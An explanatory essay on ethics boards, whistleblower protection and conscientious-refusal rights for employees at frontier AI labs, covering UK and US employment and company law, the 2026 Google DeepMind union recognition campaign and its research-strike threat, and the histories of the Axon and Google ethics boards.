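# Ethics oversight, whistleblower protection and the right to refuse work at frontier AI labs

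## The three safeguards and the company structures they would add to

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their employees have little say over which models the company releases or which customers it serves, but they do the work and know a great deal about it. Staff, lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to use that position as a check on the company, and three recur. An ethics board is a standing body that reviews projects on ethical grounds. Whistleblower protection bars employers from punishing an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A right of conscientious refusal would let employees decline a task on moral grounds and keep their jobs. Staff at Google DeepMind in London asked for an ethics board and a right of refusal in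 May 2026.

Labs already have directors, board committees, reporting lines and employment contracts. The value of each of the three safeguards depends on what these structures do without it.

### What employees know before outsiders do

When a lab tests a model before release, the people who run the tests see the results first, then their managers do. Outsiders see whatever the company chooses or has to publish. Information about incidents during internal use and about contracts spreads in much the same way. An engineer, for example, may learn about a sensitive customer when asked to build something for it.

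*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they tell the public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers do to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once people use them. These scores give a rough indication of a gap in disclosure but don't measure its current size, because they are two years old and rest on reports that the developers submitted.

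In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees argued in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that companies hold private information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, they wrote, and no duty to share it with civil society. They added that so long as governments do not oversee the labs effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account. This argument weakens as regulators and outside testers gain access of their own.

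Employees may also keep what they know to themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists reasons why staff might hold back even when an outside reviewer asks them directly: all employees may benefit from a release or a rise in the company's market value, the legal position may be unclear, and confidentiality agreements make people nervous. Employees can also be wrong, since someone who sees one alarming test result may not know what the release team did about it.

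### Which decision each safeguard changes

An ethics board influences whether a project goes ahead and in what form, but its power varies enormously. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define such a board loosely as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which would cover anything from a discussion group to a body with a veto. They mainly distinguish between internal and external boards. An internal board consists of employees, who can get information easily but could lose their jobs, and senior management can disband the board. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. Even then, the company can ignore a decision and face, at worst, liability for breach of contract.

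In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds a company that contracts the board's members. Ruling on posts is very different from deciding whether to train or sell a model.

A board is independent to the extent that management cannot choose its members, dismiss them, overrule them or withhold information from them. The last condition is easy to overlook. The outside body that is hardest for management to dismiss is also likely to be the slowest to learn what the lab is doing, so a lab could grant it a formal veto and give up very little control.

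Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protection as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activity or other wrongdoing within an organisation. Retaliation here means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or similar harm. Such a law has to specify whether it covers contractors, which subjects qualify, and to whom employees must report. Congress has answered these questions in more than fifty federal statutes, by the count in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But protection only helps information reach a recipient, and if that recipient has no power over the lab or cannot understand a technical report, the project carries on as before.

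Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could have a role in whistleblowing, as a trusted contact that carries employees' concerns to the directors. They call the idea very promising but add that it could easily make things worse. That seems right, because an employee who trusts a contact point that management secretly controls is worse off than one who has none.

A right to refuse work lets an employee decline a task, but the manager may give that task to somebody else. On its own, the right stops a project only when the employee is hard to replace or when many colleagues refuse together. It is the only one of the three safeguards that takes effect on one person's judgment, since a board must reach a majority and a regulator must find a breach.

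### Directors, committees and hotlines

Without these safeguards, management makes the decision, under a board whose duties are mostly to the company and its owners. In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, in practice its shareholders. In doing so, the director must "have regard" to employees, the community, the environment, the company's reputation and the long term. The government's explanatory notes to the Act use the phrase "enlightened shareholder value" for this approach. A director who has considered the community's interest and decided against it may well have fully met this duty.

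Enforcement is narrower still. Southgate points out in *Company law and corporate governance* that directors owe these duties to the company, which holds the right to sue over a breach. An engineer who thinks the board has risked public safety therefore can't sue for breach of these duties. The one opening in the Act is that directors must also pursue any purposes the company has other than benefiting its members, so founders could write safety into the company's constitution.

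Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, recognises the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Under the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the declared benefit. The public cannot enforce this duty, because under the next subsection, which the legal site Pocketlaw reprints, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. The same subsection contains a safe harbour that treats directors as having met their duties when they strike the balance in an informed and disinterested way.

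A Delaware judge applied the safe harbour on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* The suit, brought by current and former stockholders, failed because they had not pleaded enough facts to rebut it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as the court's first ruling on public benefit corporations. The dispute was about a sale of the company, not AI, but the ruling suggests that directors of a lab with this structure are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, and that outsiders have little means of making them do so.

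Many board directors serve part-time and depend on management for information, as Schuett and colleagues note, so a risk that managers play down may never come up for discussion. Companies usually address this with committees and internal hotlines. The Decoder reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had set up an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the committee, so at that date an employee with a concern about one of his decisions would have been reporting it to a body that included him.

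### What happens to an employee who says no

The default in American employment law is at-will employment, which lets either side end the job at any time for any reason that is not illegal. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* lists Montana as the only state that does not allow it. Illegal reasons include discrimination, retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe practices, and an employee's refusal to carry out illegal activities. This list therefore gives some protection to an engineer who refuses to falsify a safety report, but none to one who refuses to work on a lawful weapons contract, even on serious moral grounds. The guidance also exempts people who work under a signed contract or a union's collective agreement from the at-will rule, and either kind of agreement could give employees at an American lab a right to refuse work.

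Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a British employer must show that it dismissed an employee over capability, conduct, redundancy, a legal bar to doing the job, or "some other substantial reason". Acas, the conciliation service, says the last category can include dismissals because a client refuses to work with the employee or because the employee refuses new terms of employment. The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably, taking into account the employer's size and administrative resources.

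No ground in the Act mentions conscience. An employer could probably treat a refusal to do assigned work as a matter of conduct, and the question would then be whether the employer acted reasonably. A lab with thousands of staff that could have moved the objector to another team would probably find that harder to argue than a start-up of ten people.

Most employees must currently work for their employer for two years before they can bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. From 1 January 2027, the period falls to six months and the cap on compensation is removed, according to the government's page *Unfair dismissal rights*. Forbes Solicitors (2026) confirm in *Employment Rights Act 2025* that the commencement regulations are in place. The changes apply in England, Scotland and Wales. The government says the vast majority of awards fall well below the existing cap. But tribunals base compensation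 on actual and projected losses, and senior AI researchers are very highly paid, so removing the cap could matter more at a lab than almost anywhere else.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects workers against unjustified dismissal but leaves the details to national law, so an objector's position depends on the country. The general principle that dismissal must be justified is closer to the British rule than to the American one.

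### Exit, voice and refusal

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gave economists and others the standard terms for what dissatisfied people can do. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change things by speaking up (voice). A dissatisfied customer, for example, can switch brands or write to complain.

Lab employees often resign first and then speak out. William Saunders told the US Senate in September 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith" that labs would by themselves make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most mental work. He asked for mandatory transparency and an independent oversight organisation. Leaving made it easier for him to speak, but former employees no longer see test results, and what they know becomes less useful as new models replace the ones they worked on. The signatures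 on the 2024 open letter reflect the difficulty of speaking openly while still employed. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names, while six of the seven people who gave theirs appeared only as former employees of a lab.

Refusing to work on a project falls between resigning and objecting from inside. The employee withdraws their labour from that project but stays at the company, where they can still argue and watch what happens. Refusal is milder for the company than a resignation, but it may be riskier for the employee, who still reports to a manager.

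Which of these influences a company most is an open question. *Exit vs Voice*, an economic model of how outsiders influence companies, finds that divestment and boycott work less well than engagement in a competitive world. That finding doesn't transfer directly to staff, because someone selling shares can generally find a buyer, while a lab that loses a rare specialist may need months to find another. Schuett and colleagues accordingly treat a threat to leave as more serious the shorter a company is of talent.

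### Three kinds of objection

People who ask for "protection for AI workers" often have different complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the company is breaking the law, for instance by lying to a regulator about a test. The law already defines the offense, and an authority is usually responsible for investigating it. The employee needs a safe way to get the evidence to that authority, and whistleblower statutes mostly address this situation.

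In other cases the company is ignoring a danger but may be acting lawfully. Schuett and colleagues imagine an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025 that a lab could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. Later statutes have partly closed this gap. *A Right to Warn* addresses this kind of case. It calls for an anonymous route to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and for freedom to go public where no such route exists. An ethics board could also help if it learned of the flaw in time.

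Staff may also object to a project that is lawful and works as intended. Military contracts are the usual example. Whistleblower protection, however generous, is poorly suited to these cases, because a regulator has no breach to investigate and disclosure achieves little if the company has already announced the contract. The remaining options are a body with authority to turn the work down or permission for individuals to stay out of it.

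The complaints can overlap, since an employee may think a contract is both immoral and dangerous. It still helps to identify which complaint a safeguard is meant to address before judging whether it worked.

### Four questions to put to every case

1. Who decides? A board that advises leaves the decision with management, and so does a hotline. A refusing employee decides only about his or her own work.

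2. Who learns of it? A concern may stop at a line manager, or it may reach directors, a regulator or the press. Each has different powers, and some have no way of checking what they hear.

3. Who bears the cost? Usually the person who objects, through lost pay, lost shares or a damaged career. A well-designed safeguard shifts some of that to the company, whether as compensation, delay or the expense of finding someone else for the task.

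4. Can management undo it? An executive can withdraw an internal policy or dissolve a committee, perhaps in the very week when it becomes inconvenient. Cancelling a contract with an outside body is harder, and repealing a statute is beyond any one company's power.

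## The Google DeepMind union campaign of 2026

In 2026 some of Google DeepMind's London staff tried to win an ethics board and a right to refuse work by forming a union. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, had dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, so the staff knew how easily a company can withdraw its own promises. Management would find it harder to abandon an agreement with a union quietly. To get such an agreement, the staff first needed union recognition. This means that the employer accepts, voluntarily or under legal compulsion, that a union bargains for a defined group of employees, called the bargaining unit.

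### From the members' vote to the November application

Two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, ran the campaign together. They had already sought recognition at Google's wider British business. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff to support bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and its *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* listed ordinary workplace grievances, such as the layoffs of 2023 and the company's disciplinary procedures. The unions took that case to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on recognition disputes, which published its decisions as *CAC Outcome* (2025). The case had not led to recognition by May 2026, when a DeepMind spokesperson said that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union.

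The complaint at DeepMind was mainly about military customers. In a vote of CWU members there, 98% backed a request for union recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that DeepMind's employees as a whole had not voted, although many headlines, including her own, might suggest they had. The 98% therefore covers only people who had already joined a union. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage without the number of voters and dates the vote to May, while Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*, relying on the Guardian, dates it to April.

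On 5 May the unions wrote to Google's management and gave it 10 working days to recognise them or agree to negotiate. Union statements and press reports from that month give the following demands:

- Google should stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore its commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
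- It should create an independent ethics oversight body.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection. Gizmodo found this demand in a list that CWU's technology branch had posted.
- Google should give assurances about redundancies caused by automation. A DeepMind employee added this one in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine*.

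Some staff wanted more, and one researcher told Nolan that the union might win a seat in the company's ethics reviews, in deployment decisions, "or even on the Alphabet board". The formal request for recognition was much narrower. According to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, the unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, the same three subjects as in the earlier petition.

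DeepMind's leadership declined voluntary recognition in a letter of 19 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, the conciliation service. A Google spokeswoman called this "a standard next step". The offer also postponed any compulsory process. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that it opened a window of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend by agreement. According to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian report, the company told staff by email that the talks could lead within months to a vote of all eligible employees, and that it would treat people the same whether or not they joined a union.

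The unions said the talks achieved little. John Chadfield, CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". His remarks appear in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report. Google's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, responded that the company had acted in good faith from the start and had communicated openly with employees and the unions.

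Google did reach an agreement with a different union that autumn. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reported on 3 November that Prospect would be able to speak to Google's employees across the UK. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*. Google said it had signed to comply with new employment law. Such access lets a union hold meetings in the offices and recruit members, but the employer doesn't have to bargain with it.

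On 12 November CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for recognition at DeepMind. The organisers expected a ballot in the coming months and emailed all UK staff the same day to urge them to take part. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the London staff would be "voting on a union soon". She gives no date, and neither her article nor Bot Mutiny's mentions the Committee ordering a ballot.

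The two articles also give different figures for how many people could vote. Bot Mutiny puts the number at roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles", while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200, which she treats as the whole London office. They may be describing different groups. In May, CWU referred to "over 1,000 workers".

### How a union wins recognition against the employer's wishes

Most recognition in Britain is voluntary, and A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* describes the compulsory route as the slower, more technical back-up. It works roughly as follows, according to Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) and the reports of the DeepMind case:

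1. The union writes to the employer, which has 10 working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. An offer of talks adds another 20 working days or more.

2. If this fails, the union can apply to the Committee. It must show that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit are members, and that no other independent union already has recognition for anyone in the unit.

3. The Committee decides whether the proposed unit is appropriate. It pays particular attention to whether the unit is compatible with effective management, which prevents a union from picking out only the teams where it is strong. If the Committee prefers a different unit, the union has to pass the tests in step 2 again for that group.

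4. The Committee decides whether to grant recognition, normally after a ballot of everyone in the unit, whether or not they belong to the union. A simple majority of the votes cast is enough.

5. If the union wins, the employer must bargain with it. It doesn't have to agree to anything.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made steps 2 and 4 considerably easier. Before 6 April 2026, a union applying for recognition also had to show that most of the unit would probably support recognition, which is why the earlier petition at Google UK asked for signatures. The official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* confirms that unions no longer need this evidence. The Act also abolished the rule that at least 40% of everyone in the unit had to vote in favour. In a unit of 1,200 people, the old rule required 480 votes for the union regardless of turnout. Now, if 600 people vote, 301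 votes in favour are enough.

Ministers can also lower the 10% membership test to as little as 2%. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) treats a reduction as settled, but Lewis Silkin wrote on 24 November that nobody yet knew whether or when it would happen. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that the figure stays at 10% until new regulations arrive. The unions at DeepMind therefore need about 100 to 120 members in the unit. Google can't dilute the unions' share by hiring, because people who join the company after the application don't count towards the unit and can't vote, according to Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*.

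If the Committee accepts the application, we will know that about a tenth of the staff have joined the union, but only a vote will show whether most of the staff want one.

The first dispute could be over the bargaining unit. If the unions have proposed only staff in product-focused roles, Google could argue that it makes no sense to bargain separately for some of the people who work on the same models. The Central Arbitration Committee had to decide the bargaining unit in 13 cases in 2025–26 and accepted the union's proposal in nine, according to the *CAC Annual Report 2025 26*. It received 76 applications for recognition that year.

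The recognition process can take more than a year. CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared on 1 June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it. A case of the same length at DeepMind would run until late 2027, though CWU brought the Apple application under the older rules and the parties at DeepMind can settle at any stage.

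### The staff who might vote no

Hewett said that Google had listened both to staff who want a union and to staff who oppose one. He did not say why some staff oppose it, and every employee Nolan and Steinhorn quote supports it. The case against the union is therefore hard to report, and readers can easily underestimate it.

Some employees may object to the campaign because they believe the armed forces of a democracy should have good AI. Others may share the worries about military contracts but not want a union negotiating their salaries, particularly if they have rare skills and expect to do better alone. The campaign asks both groups to accept its position on military contracts together with union pay bargaining.

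Steinhorn's interviewees say that DeepMind's management at first argued that unions were undemocratic. She thinks this failed to persuade people, since unions exist to negotiate for as many people as take part. A narrower and better argument is that, with no minimum turnout, a ballot in which 200 out of 1,200 people voted could commit the rest to union representation. But opponents can prevent this by voting, and the organisers say they hope for a turnout above 50%.

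A recent ballot at Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, should make the organisers cautious. Staff at its British studios voted 75.3% to 24.7% against union recognition in November 2026, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). They were also skilled technology workers in an industry with few unions, but the comparison isn't close, because their ballot was about pay, leave and similar matters and ran during the launch of the company's biggest game. Still, the result shows that an active and well-publicised campaign can have the support of only a quarter of voters.

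### What Google would have to bargain about

Steinhorn reports that, in DeepMind's view, if the unions win, they could negotiate only over holiday, pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies employees work on. LBC also understood that business strategy and corporate governance were outside the scope of bargaining.

Google is probably right about what the law can force it to do. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 has two definitions of collective bargaining. The one in its schedule on compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays, unless the parties agree to add other subjects. The unions' formal request probably mentioned only those three because they were what the Committee could grant.

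The Act's general definition is far wider. In Lewis Silkin's summary, a collective agreement can deal with terms and conditions of employment, hiring and dismissal, "allocation of work or duties", disciplinary matters and several other subjects. A right to refuse work would fit because it would be a term of employment, it concerns who does which task, and it limits when the company may discipline someone. Google and the unions could therefore put a refusal right into a collective agreement, but the Committee can't make Google discuss one.

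There may be a partial way round this. A right to refuse work is worth little if the objector loses a bonus, and a rule that nobody loses money for declining a project is arguably a rule about pay. The unions could try to bring that rule into compulsory bargaining, though Google would surely contest its inclusion, and the rule itself would not give anyone permission to refuse work.

An ethics body is harder to fit even into the wide definition. A panel that reviews Google's contracts with governments helps govern the company, but it doesn't set terms of employment or allocate work. The unions would have a stronger case if they asked for a panel to hear disputes between employees and managers over refusals, because this would be part of a procedure for allocating work and handling discipline. Such a panel might gain influence over a project if it kept upholding refusals to work on it, but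 it would be much weaker than the independent oversight body that the staff have asked for.

A right to refuse work may also be easier to enforce than a promise to set up an ethics body. Most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only", as Lewis Silkin puts it. Neither side can sue over them unless they are in writing and expressly say that they are legally enforceable. But some terms of a collective agreement can become part of individual employees' contracts. If a clause allowed an employee to decline work for a military customer and entitled her to comparable work at the same pay, and it became part of her contract, she could sue Google for breaking it, even if the union couldn't. A clause promising an ethics body gives no particular employee anything to claim. If Google later dissolved the body, the union's main recourse would be industrial action, meaning a strike or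 some lesser refusal to work normally.

Recognition would also give the union a right to information, which matters for safety. An employer must give a recognised union the information it needs to bargain meaningfully, and the union can ask the Committee for a disclosure order if they disagree. The employer must also consult the union on health and safety if the union asks. Lewis Silkin says that bargaining has a broad legal meaning for disclosure purposes, but a union recognised only for pay, hours and holidays would have great difficulty using the disclosure right to see a defence contract or the results of a model's safety tests.

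Recognition may still be useful even though it leaves out the demands that started the campaign. The unions would meet management regularly and could raise other subjects, which Google would be free to decline but might prefer to settle. The researcher who spoke to Nolan thought that employees' leverage had never been very direct and had always worked by making controversial projects too troublesome to continue. On this view, the legal scope of bargaining matters less than the staff's ability to disrupt such projects.

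### Research strikes

The campaign's most unusual threat is the "research strike". Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes it as staff abstaining from work that they expect to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini AI assistant. In May, DeepMind employees around the world were considering research strikes and in-person protests. Participants in a research strike would presumably still come to work and do other tasks. A researcher might, for example, fix bugs and review colleagues' code but stop looking for better ways to train the next Gemini model.

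This would be slow to hurt the company, and managers might struggle to detect it, since research often produces nothing for months anyway. It also carries legal risk, because industrial action normally breaches the employee's contract, even when employees refuse only part of their work. An employer that refuses to accept partial work can generally withhold pay.

British law protects industrial action only if the union holds a proper ballot of the members it is calling on, gives the employer notice and is acting over a trade dispute. The employer doesn't have to recognise the union. The 1992 Act defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, dismissal, discipline or the allocation of work. If these conditions are met, the employer can't sue the union for inducing its members to break their contracts,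 and the members have protection against dismissal for taking part. Union members who start a research strike without the union's backing usually can't claim unfair dismissal if the company fires them during it. For DeepMind staff in other countries, protection would depend on local law.

The difficult condition for DeepMind's staff is the requirement of a trade dispute. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that there was no trade dispute, because the union was objecting to where the BBC sent its pictures, not to its members' terms of employment. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the result could have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term allowing members to refuse to take part in such broadcasts.

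At DeepMind, a strike to make Google cancel its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries would resemble the one the court stopped. Striking instead for a contractual right to refuse military work would be closer to Denning's alternative and have a much better chance of protection.

A strike would still be legally risky if the union framed its demand as a contract term. In *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), a House of Lords case about the federation's demands on a shipowner, Lord Cross rejected the idea that a union can turn any dispute into a trade dispute by demanding a suitable contract term. Later that year Parliament added the words "wholly or mainly" to the definition of a trade dispute, so a court would ask what the dispute was chiefly about. Google's lawyers could point to the campaign's own publicity. Computer Weekly says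 that the staff are seeking to end the use of Google AI by two militaries, and according to Bot Mutiny they intend to demand that Google back out of those contracts once they have a union. Stressing the contracts in public makes it harder for the organisers to argue that a strike is mainly about terms of employment.

The union could reduce this risk by balloting only on the right to refuse work, and only after Google had rejected it in negotiations. A strike over pay or redundancies would carry even less risk. The threat of a strike is still hypothetical. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who supported the union before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" but that she wasn't saying one was close.

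### What the demands leave open

In their published demands, the staff call for an independent ethics body but don't say who would appoint its members. If Google appoints them, it can choose people who are unlikely to object. If the union does, Google will say the body represents one side of a dispute. Obvious compromises are to have an outside party appoint the members, or to have each side appoint an equal number and add a neutral chair, but the campaign hasn't publicly proposed either.

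They also do not say whether the body's decisions would bind the company. An advisory body might have changed nothing about the military contracts, since Google went ahead with its Pentagon agreement in April despite written objections from more than 600 employees. A body with a veto would take over decisions that Google's management now makes, and the company seems unlikely to concede this to a union that represents about a thousand people in one city. It is also unclear whether the body would review only DeepMind's research or also what Google Cloud sells to governments. Reviewing those sales would matter more to the campaigners, since the military customers buy from Google. Members without security clearance might be unable to learn what they were supposed to judge in contracts that involve classified work.

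The refusal right also has gaps. Either someone must decide whether an objection is moral, or management must accept the employee's word. The staff have not said publicly whether an objector would be entitled to other work at the same level, or what would happen if a whole team refused at once. Google would probably want a limit on team refusals.

The largest gap concerns what counts as contributing to a project. Steinhorn's interviewees want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that "may enable" governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. A right to refuse works well when a military project has its own code and team, but the Pentagon agreement covers Gemini, the general-purpose model that Google also sells to everyone else. The DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork concedes that modern models generalise well beyond what their developers trained them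 for, so engineers can end up contributing to military AI unintentionally. Most DeepMind researchers would rarely have occasion to use a right that covers only work done specially for a military customer. If the right also covers anything such a customer might later use, a researcher could refuse to improve Gemini at all, and Google would in effect have agreed in advance to a research strike.

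## Ethics boards at Axon and Google

The ethics body that DeepMind's staff want would not be the first at Google. The company promised DeepMind an ethics board when it bought the lab in 2014, and in 2019 it announced an advisory council that lasted nine days. The most thorough trial of such a body was at Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and is the country's largest seller of police body cameras. A board of outside experts advised Axon on AI for four years, and its members published detailed accounts of what happened.

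### Axon and face recognition

Axon set up its board in 2018 to advise on new policing products, not to approve them. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and law enforcement. Axon chose the first members and later added others they suggested. It paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Members had to keep quiet about products in development but could discuss anything Axon had made public. Axon also published operating principles in which it promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns.

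The arrangement worked fairly well at first. Members complained that Axon's presentations took up too much of the early meetings, so the company began sending short videos in advance. It also brought in the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to draft agendas and help with research. Employees could take concerns about a product to a board member who acted as ombudsperson. As of June 2019, Axon had not refused any of the board's requests for information.

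The board's main advice that month was about face recognition on body cameras. Members considered three uses they expected to be less controversial, such as finding missing people whose families had registered them. They concluded that the technology was too unreliable, especially for women, young people and people of colour, and asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching. Axon agreed on 27 June, the day the report came out, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board* (2019). But in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, the chief executive, Rick Smith, says only that Axon won't sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

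Axon gave up little with this concession, since it had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The board probably influenced Axon, at least where executives had not yet committed themselves.

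### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. The board considered a single use, in which an officer faces an armed person, can't safely get within the Taser's range of 25 feet, and might otherwise shoot. It designed a pilot for this use with strict safeguards. For example, the drone couldn't fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the use of force was lawful, and Axon could disable the product if a police force misused it.

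In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against going ahead with the drone, even with every safeguard in place. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought a trial in a few cities was justified. The eight against accepted that the drone might save lives but doubted that the safeguards would hold up. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Many enforce their own policies poorly, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. The eight therefore objected mainly to the customers rather than the device, and a similar objection applies to selling a general-purpose AI model to an army.

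On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones would be kept in school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly them using the school's cameras. The board had never assessed this use and had only just started writing up its reasons for rejecting the much narrower one. Axon told members shortly before the announcement, and they urged it to wait. Barry Friedman, a law professor on the board, recalls in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Smith to consult them first. In his defence, Smith said in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

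Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say nine of eleven members resigned, perhaps because the board had eleven members in 2019. The resigning members say nine of twelve, which fits the eight-to-four vote.

The board's vote did not stop Smith, but the resignations and the publicity around them did within four days. Members could resign only once, though. The board disbanded, and Axon replaced it with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. Friedman and colleagues report that by January 2023 Smith was again trying to win public acceptance for armed drones. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, according to The Markup.

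### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, including a philosopher, a former American diplomat and several AI researchers. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss hard issues such as face recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

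MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member* names two controversial appointees: Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. James drew far more anger. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), 2,476 employees signed a 1 April letter arguing that choosing her put closeness to power above the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. More than 300 people outside Google also signed, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019). Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn.

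On 4 April Google added a note to its original post saying it was ending the council, which couldn't "function as we wanted". The staff had asked Google to remove one member, but ending the council removed whatever outside scrutiny it would have provided.

Google presumably wanted a range of political views on the council. There is a case for that, since a panel made up only of people the staff admire would have little credibility with a conservative government. But Google seems to have done little to find out beforehand whom its employees would accept. Any ethics board at DeepMind would face the same argument over appointments, and a union would be involved.

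### What became of DeepMind's ethics board

Google's promise to DeepMind was older and potentially far stronger. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, says in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee the lab's work. He adds that he was not privy to the negotiations. A separate panel for DeepMind's health projects first met in June 2016, but the main board made no visible progress.

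9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine *1843*, later reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. It would give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. The board's membership was secret, but all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on the board. If so, it protected DeepMind from Google, but would have been little help to an engineer who disagreed with the founders.

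DeepMind also spent years trying to negotiate a more independent corporate structure. In April 2021 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff the effort was over, according to Fudzilla (2021). He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder who had moved to Google, already sat on the board, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join. It is unclear what remained of the earlier agreement.

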